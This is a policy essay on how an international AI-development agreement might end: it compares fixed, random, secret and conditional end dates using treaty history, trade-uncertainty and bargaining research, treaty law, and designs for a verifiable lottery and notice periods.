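Treaties have often had uncertain ends, but because of politics rather than by design. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991, few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear by December. Treaty members always face some risk of this kind, which resembles a hazard rate. Unlike the odds in a lottery, the size of this risk is unknown, and members can change it by their own actions.

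An end date set by a withdrawal clause is even less random, because the member that plans to leave knows before anyone else and can choose a time that suits it. Japan's government could start designing battleships that exceeded the treaty limits while the other members still didn't know whether it would give notice. The closest model is Salmi's, in which each party privately knows its own exit date, although Japan had to reveal its date two years in advance.

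### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of an end clause

New START had a fixed term and lasted 15 years, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration and lasted 30. The difference may not be due to their end clauses, because negotiators don't choose those clauses at random. They may choose a short fixed term because they distrust one another or expect conditions to change quickly. Such a treaty would be more likely to fail even if its end date had no effect on anyone's behaviour. Governments may also accept an unlimited commitment only when they have to give up little, which would make the treaty more likely to last whatever its end clause.

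The timing of these decisions also has other plausible explanations. Japan's notice followed years of conflict over Manchuria and the ratios limiting its navy. Russia's suspension followed the invasion of Ukraine, and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal followed a change of president. With only four agreements and at least four plausible explanations for each, comparing them cannot show how much the end clause contributed.

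It might help to compare the same treaty before and after its end date changed, but other events complicate that comparison for both New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New START's remaining life went from a few days to five years in early 2021, but inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic, and the invasion of Ukraine began only a year later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members replaced its original 25-year term with an indefinite one in 1995, when the end of the Cold War was also changing their nuclear policies.

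Preparations such as laying keels, signing contracts and giving official notice also leave records, while a successful secret violation may never come to light. Historians know of the *Yamato*'s early designs partly because Japan lost a war and its opponents could question the people involved. The apparent absence of last-minute violations in these cases is therefore weaker evidence than the clear signs of preparation. Finke mentions that several parties violated the Washington treaty in spirit or outright, but doesn't say whether violations became more common towards the end.

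The choice of cases also creates a bias, because the four agreements were selected for their interesting end clauses and well-documented disputes or renegotiations. Treaties that expired quietly, or that members renewed without difficulty, attract less attention. If many of those treaties had fixed end dates, the four cases would make such dates look more dangerous than they are.

A larger sample would reduce some of these problems. Finke cites a study by Koremenos and Nau of notice periods in 86 international agreements. With a sample of that size, researchers could compare treaties on similar subjects and check whether violations and military spending rise as a fixed end date approaches. But few of the treaties would concern a technology in which a lead of a few months might be decisive. There are also no treaties with random or concealed end dates to include, so the comparison could test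 whether end-game defection occurs but not whether those two remedies reduce it.

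## What an uncertain end costs in planning and legitimacy

Even if a random or concealed end date deterred every violation, governments would have to run an expensive joint project without knowing when it would stop. They would also have to persuade legislators and citizens to accept a monopoly with no known end date.

### Decisions that depend on the date

Members would have to decide how much to spend on data centres for the joint body. The body would need to recruit researchers who might lose their jobs at short notice. Each country would have to decide how many of its own engineers and chips to keep in reserve. Regulators would need to have rules, inspectors and test laboratories ready by the day companies could train frontier models again. Companies would have to choose between building on the joint body's models and preparing to develop their own.

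Suppose the joint body can build a facility for 100. Construction takes two years, after which the facility brings members 20 a year until the agreement ends. Under a fixed ten-year term, the facility operates for eight years and brings in 160. If the agreement instead has a 10 percent chance of ending at the close of each year, its average life is also ten years, and on average the facility operates for 8.1 years and brings in 162.

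Members therefore lose nothing on average, but they take a much larger risk. The agreement has a 19 percent chance of ending before the facility opens and a 47 percent chance of ending before the facility has paid for itself.

The random end has an advantage later on. Under the fixed term, a facility started in year five or later would cost more than it brought in, so members would stop building before the halfway point. Under the random end, the agreement's expected remaining life is always ten years, so a new facility is as good an investment in year eight as in year one.

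### The threat of higher tariffs on China

Trade policy provides some evidence of how much this kind of uncertainty discourages investment. The United States gave China its ordinary tariff rates in 1980, but only temporarily. After the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted every year in the 1990s on whether to revoke those rates, and the House of Representatives voted to do so three times. China never lost the low rates, and they became permanent after it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. In 2000, the average tariff on Chinese goods was 4 percent, but it would have been 31 percent if Congress had revoked the ordinary rates.

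Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, used this episode to separate the effect of the threat from that of the tariffs, which hardly changed. Across about 3,000 product categories, Chinese exports to the United States grew faster between 2000 and 2005 where revocation would have done more damage. This remained true when they accounted for changes in Chinese exports to other countries and in American imports from elsewhere, which the threat didn't directly affect.

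Handley and Limão estimate that exporters had behaved as if they faced a 13 percent chance each year of losing the low tariffs. Removing the threat raised exports by about 38 percent and accounted for over a third of their growth in that period. American consumers gained as much from its removal as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. Handley and Limão attribute 71 percent of the effect on exports to the reduction in uncertainty itself, and the rest to a lower expected tariff.

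The estimate depends on beliefs about an event that never happened, and some of the growth may have another explanation. Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl, in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, cite research in which the long-run response to trade liberalisation is more than three times the short-run response. The 1980 tariff cut was largest for the products that had most to lose from revocation. A delayed response to that cut would therefore look much like a response to the end of the threat.

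But a 13 percent yearly risk isn't large compared with what a random end might require. With a temptation payoff of 41 and a three-month detection lag, the highest hazard rate that still deters violations gives the agreement a 19 percent chance of ending each year.

Handley and Limão found the effect only in industries where exporters had to pay entry costs that they couldn't recover. If the same is true of an AI agreement, an uncertain end date should do little to discourage spending on chips and data centres, because members could use or sell them afterwards. It should do more to discourage spending on the inspection systems, specialised regulators and joint body that enforce the agreement, since these lose most of their value when it ends. Members would also have more reason to prepare to compete after the agreement, because that preparation becomes useful once it ends.

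### Investment before a renegotiation

An agreement's end may lead to new negotiations rather than a race, but the prospect of those negotiations can also discourage investment. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models climate agreements that cap emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in green technology. A country with many wind turbines can cut emissions cheaply, so others will demand deeper cuts from it in the next round. Countries foresee this and invest less as the negotiations approach, which economists call the hold-up problem. Very short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement.

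Suppose a unit of technology costs k and retains a share s of its value in the next period, after discounting. While the agreement has more than one period left, a country keeps all the remaining value, so using the unit for one period costs it (1 − s)k. In the last period before a renegotiation, that cost rises to (1 − s/n)k because the new bargain will divide the remaining value equally among all n countries. With five countries and s at 0.8, the cost rises from 20 to 84 percent of the purchase price.

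A random end would spread this effect over the whole agreement. If each period had a 10 percent chance of leading to renegotiation, the cost would be about 26 percent of the purchase price in every period, which is also the average under a fixed end after ten periods. Investment would be slightly lower throughout instead of falling sharply in the last period.

Harstad finds that a longer agreement postpones the hold-up problem but also commits countries to limits that new information may show to be wrong. The more uncertain countries are about the future, the shorter the agreement should be. This probably favours short terms for AI agreements, because few people can say what limits would make sense in ten years. Chips also lose value quickly, so past investment in them does less to weaken a country's position in the next round of negotiations.

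However, countries in Harstad's model weaken their bargaining position by investing in green technology, whereas a country with its own frontier data centres would strengthen its position because it could threaten to leave. Members might therefore build too much of this capacity before a renegotiation. Green technology is more like anything that helps a country live with the restrictions, such as replacing frontier models with narrow ones across its economy. A country that had done this could expect others to ask it for further concessions.

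A short first term may also help if an important country refuses to join. In Harstad's model, if one country is missing, the others may sign for a single period so that it can join in the next round. Because everyone then invests less, the absent country loses too, which gives it a reason to join from the start. When a country's absence can't affect the agreement's length, no more than three countries take part.

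Harstad argues that the better way to update an agreement is to keep the old limits in force until countries agree on new ones, rather than let it expire. Each country then has reason to invest so that it can tolerate the old limits while it bargains. These limits should be stricter than anyone wants in the long run, so that countries have a reason to replace them.

### Why governments like fixed terms

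Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that most agreements in a random sample from the UN's treaty collection have a finite term, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. Most of the nine treaties in Finke's survey have no such term, which makes them unusual.

One explanation is that finite terms serve as insurance. States may refuse to join an agreement if they fear that events will make it a bad bargain, and a finite term limits how long they would have to put up with it. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use finite terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. Koremenos (2009), in a working paper also titled *The Continent of International Law*, identified uncertainty about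 future circumstances as a problem in 66 percent of 145 agreements.

Ending an agreement by lottery is poor insurance for its members, because a member that regretted the agreement would have no end date to wait for, and the draw might end the agreement when everybody wanted it to continue. A conditional end is better insurance if the condition reflects members' worries. For example, a country that fears being bound by restrictions that are no longer useful would want the agreement to end once AI is safe.

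A limited term also lets members learn from experience. In an earlier model by Koremenos, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), parties who are unsure how an agreement's gains will be divided want a limited term followed by renegotiation, as in the original Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exception is when other influences on the outcome make it too hard to tell how the agreement is working. This could be a serious difficulty for AI. If five years passed without a disaster, members might not know whether the monopoly was the reason.

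Precedent may also matter. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional environment strongly influences how long states make their agreements. Negotiators who want a lottery would have no earlier treaty to copy.

### Registration and ratification

The law treats a secret date, a published lottery and a published condition very differently. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every treaty with the UN Secretariat as soon as possible, and the Secretariat must publish it. No party can invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, including the Security Council and the International Court of Justice. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat*, this duty is meant to ensure publicity. Since 1978, the Secretariat has been able to choose not to publish certain bilateral treaties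 in full, but this option would not normally cover an exclusive arrangement, which would usually have more than two members.

If members put the end date in a secret annex and registered the annex, the UN would publish it. If they didn't register it, a member that believed the agreement was still in force couldn't cite the annex as proof before the Security Council. Members might avoid this problem by publishing a clause that authorises a custodian to choose the date later. The registered text would then be complete, although a lawyer could argue that the custodian's choice is also part of the agreement. A lottery or a condition avoids the problem because members can publish the whole rule.

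Parliaments often approve treaties without knowing how long they will last. When they ratified the Washington Naval Treaty, they knew its earliest end date but not when a party would give notice to end it. Using a published lottery to set the end date is similar, since legislators know as much about the date as anyone else. With a published condition, they know the test but must trust whoever certifies the result.

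A secret end date is harder to defend if the government knows it when asking parliament to approve the agreement. Ministers could say the agreement might last 15 years when they knew it would last six. Legislators could protect themselves by insisting on a published range, such as five to 15 years, and that nobody choose the date until every member has ratified. Even so, a constitutional court might object that parliament had handed over a decision it should have made itself.

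Governments could show the end date to a few legislators, as some do with intelligence budgets, but this would make a leak more likely. If five countries each briefed ten people, and each person had an independent 1 percent chance per year of revealing the date, the chance of a leak in the first year would be 39 percent.

### What treaty law allows

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) doesn't require treaties to have an end date. Under Article 54, a treaty can end in whatever way its own provisions specify, so members could use a lottery or a condition. Members can also end any treaty by unanimous consent, so a concealed or random end is binding only as long as at least one member wants to keep it. If they all prefer a known date, they can replace the clause, and if the lottery ends the agreement at a bad time, they can sign a new one.

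Members might expect this and assume the agreement will continue after the draw. That expectation would help deter violations, because a violator would still have something to lose. But it would also make the monopoly's promised end less believable.

Article 56 lets members withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause only in the limited cases described earlier, and requires them to give at least 12 months' notice, according to the text reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization. Negotiators who omit a withdrawal clause to keep the end uncertain may therefore cause a dispute over whether members can leave at all.

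Article 62 lets a member leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential reason for joining, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A sudden advance in AI would probably not qualify, since the parties made the agreement because they expected such advances. An uncertain end would also make the remaining obligations hard for a court to measure, because nobody would know how long they would last.

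### The case for an interim monopoly

Forethought favours a time limit because the joint project might turn into a world government, and people could design a better one later. The project's governing board would probably have the final say on how its AI systems behave, so rules that a few governments negotiated in a hurry could end up governing the world. Forethought holds this view only weakly, and says the possibility of a world government makes an interim arrangement more desirable but does not settle whether it is best overall.

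Forethought's voting proposal shows why the first set of rules might need replacing. It would fix each country's share of the votes, because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

A time limit also reduces the danger that members' leaders will abuse the monopoly. In a simplified model, Forethought assumes that each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian aims. If one leader controlled the project, the chance that at least one of five successive leaders had such aims would be 67 percent. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance that all four had such aims would be 0.16 percent at any one time and about 0.8 percent over five sets of leaders. In this model, shared control reduces the danger more than a time limit does. But the figures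 treat the leaders as independent, and political movements often spread across borders.

An open-ended monopoly can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Members that benefit can refuse to end it, while the others gradually lose the engineers and computing capacity they would need to manage alone. A time limit is a weak defence once the project is powerful enough to ignore it, so the limit has to take effect before then.

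Harstad's advice to keep the old terms in force during renegotiation is risky for the same reason. His climate limits are uncomfortable for everybody, but the terms of an AI monopoly may suit its strongest member, which would then have no reason to accept new ones. Negotiators could instead choose a default that nobody likes. For example, if members missed their deadline, the ban on national projects could continue and the joint body could also have to stop training more capable models. Everybody would then have a reason to reach an agreement, unless some member wanted all development to stop.

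A published condition is the easiest uncertain end to justify to the public, because the monopoly lasts only while there is a stated reason for it. A lottery is impartial but arbitrary. It might end the monopoly a month before researchers solved an important safety problem, or keep it going for years afterwards. A secret date is the hardest to justify, since citizens who never knew the deadline can't complain that it has passed.

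Countries outside the agreement would have similar concerns. Forethought warns that fear of a world government could lead them to steal models, take shortcuts on safety or launch attacks, and recommends giving them credible assurances about their sovereignty. Telling them that the monopoly will end on a secret date is unlikely to reassure them.

### Who keeps the date or runs the draw

If the end date is secret, somebody has to keep it, and that custodian would be an obvious target for spies and could change the date under pressure. Cryptography can solve part of this problem by letting members detect a changed date. At the start, the custodian could publish a digital fingerprint of the date, a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Because ten years contain only about 3,650 possible dates, anyone could test them all, so the custodian would have to combine the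 date with a long random number before computing the code. When the agreement ended, members could check that the date and the number produced the published code.

This would prove that nobody had changed the date, but not whether anyone had read it. Members could split the secret into five pieces and require any four to recover it, but they would then have to put the pieces together regularly to notice when the day arrived. A sealed device could check the calendar for them, but they would have to trust the people who built it.

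A public lottery held every quarter avoids the risk that a sealed end date will be stolen or leaked, because the date doesn't exist until the draw. A sealed date that no member knows affects behaviour in much the same way as a random one, so the lottery is better for almost every purpose.

Members can run the draw themselves, without an outsider. Each could secretly choose a number from 0 to 39 and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Once all the fingerprints were public, members would reveal their numbers and add them up. The agreement would end if the total were divisible by 40, which gives a 2.5 percent chance of ending each quarter and an average life of ten years. If even one member chooses its number at random and keeps it secret until the reveal, the others can't influence the result by how they choose theirs.

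Members could still cheat by refusing to reveal their numbers. The last member to reveal can calculate the result before anyone else, and if a refusal led to a new draw, that member could prolong the agreement by refusing whenever the total would end it. To prevent this, members could require each member to deposit a recoverable copy of its number before the draw.

Members could learn little from the results alone about whether the lottery was fair. With these odds, a fair lottery has a 13 percent chance of keeping the agreement in force for more than 20 years. Members would have to check the procedure, including the software and the people with access to it.

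### Minimum terms and notice

A published lottery would be easier to plan around if it came with a guaranteed minimum term and a notice period. Suppose members hold a draw every year from the end of year five, each with a 20 percent chance of ending the agreement one year later. The agreement would still last ten years on average, but the facility from the earlier example would be certain to operate for at least four years. The chance that it wouldn't pay for itself would fall from 47 to 20 percent, and members would lose at most 20 instead of the full 100.

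Guaranteeing part of an agreement's term leaves less time for the random part, which raises the hazard rate. A 20 percent chance of ending each year, spread evenly over the year, is a hazard rate of about 0.223. This exceeds the limit of 0.205 for a temptation payoff of 41 and a three-month detection lag. To stay within that limit, the random part must last at least 4.9 years on average, however long the guaranteed part is. With five guaranteed years and one year's notice, the whole agreement would have to last about 10.9 years on average, so governments can't get both predictability and a short agreement this way.

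Notice also restores backward induction, because once the draw has triggered the end, everyone knows the last day. The table shows how many three-month detection lags fit in each notice period and what a country could build in that time, using construction times from Finke and the earlier preparation example.

| Notice | Detection lags | What a country could build |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | A frontier data centre at the fastest pace so far |
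| 12 months | 4 | A gigawatt data centre at the fastest planned pace |
| 24 months | 8 | The full capacity in the preparation example |

Finke's recommended four months is short compared with existing treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. It would limit the time for violations, but regulators might struggle to prepare for private frontier development that quickly. Governments may need even longer for new treaties. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for the United States to pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses certain thresholds, while countries draft agreements on how to govern it. Forethought considers this potentially feasible, but only if the countries can agree quickly enough.

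Longer notice spares members the need to stand ready from the first day. In the preparation example, with two years' notice a country could wait for the draw before building anything, cutting its expected spending from 80 to 16. But all its rivals would start building at the same time, with eight detection lags left in which to break the rules. Japan and Britain used the Washington Naval Treaty's two years' notice to prepare in this way.
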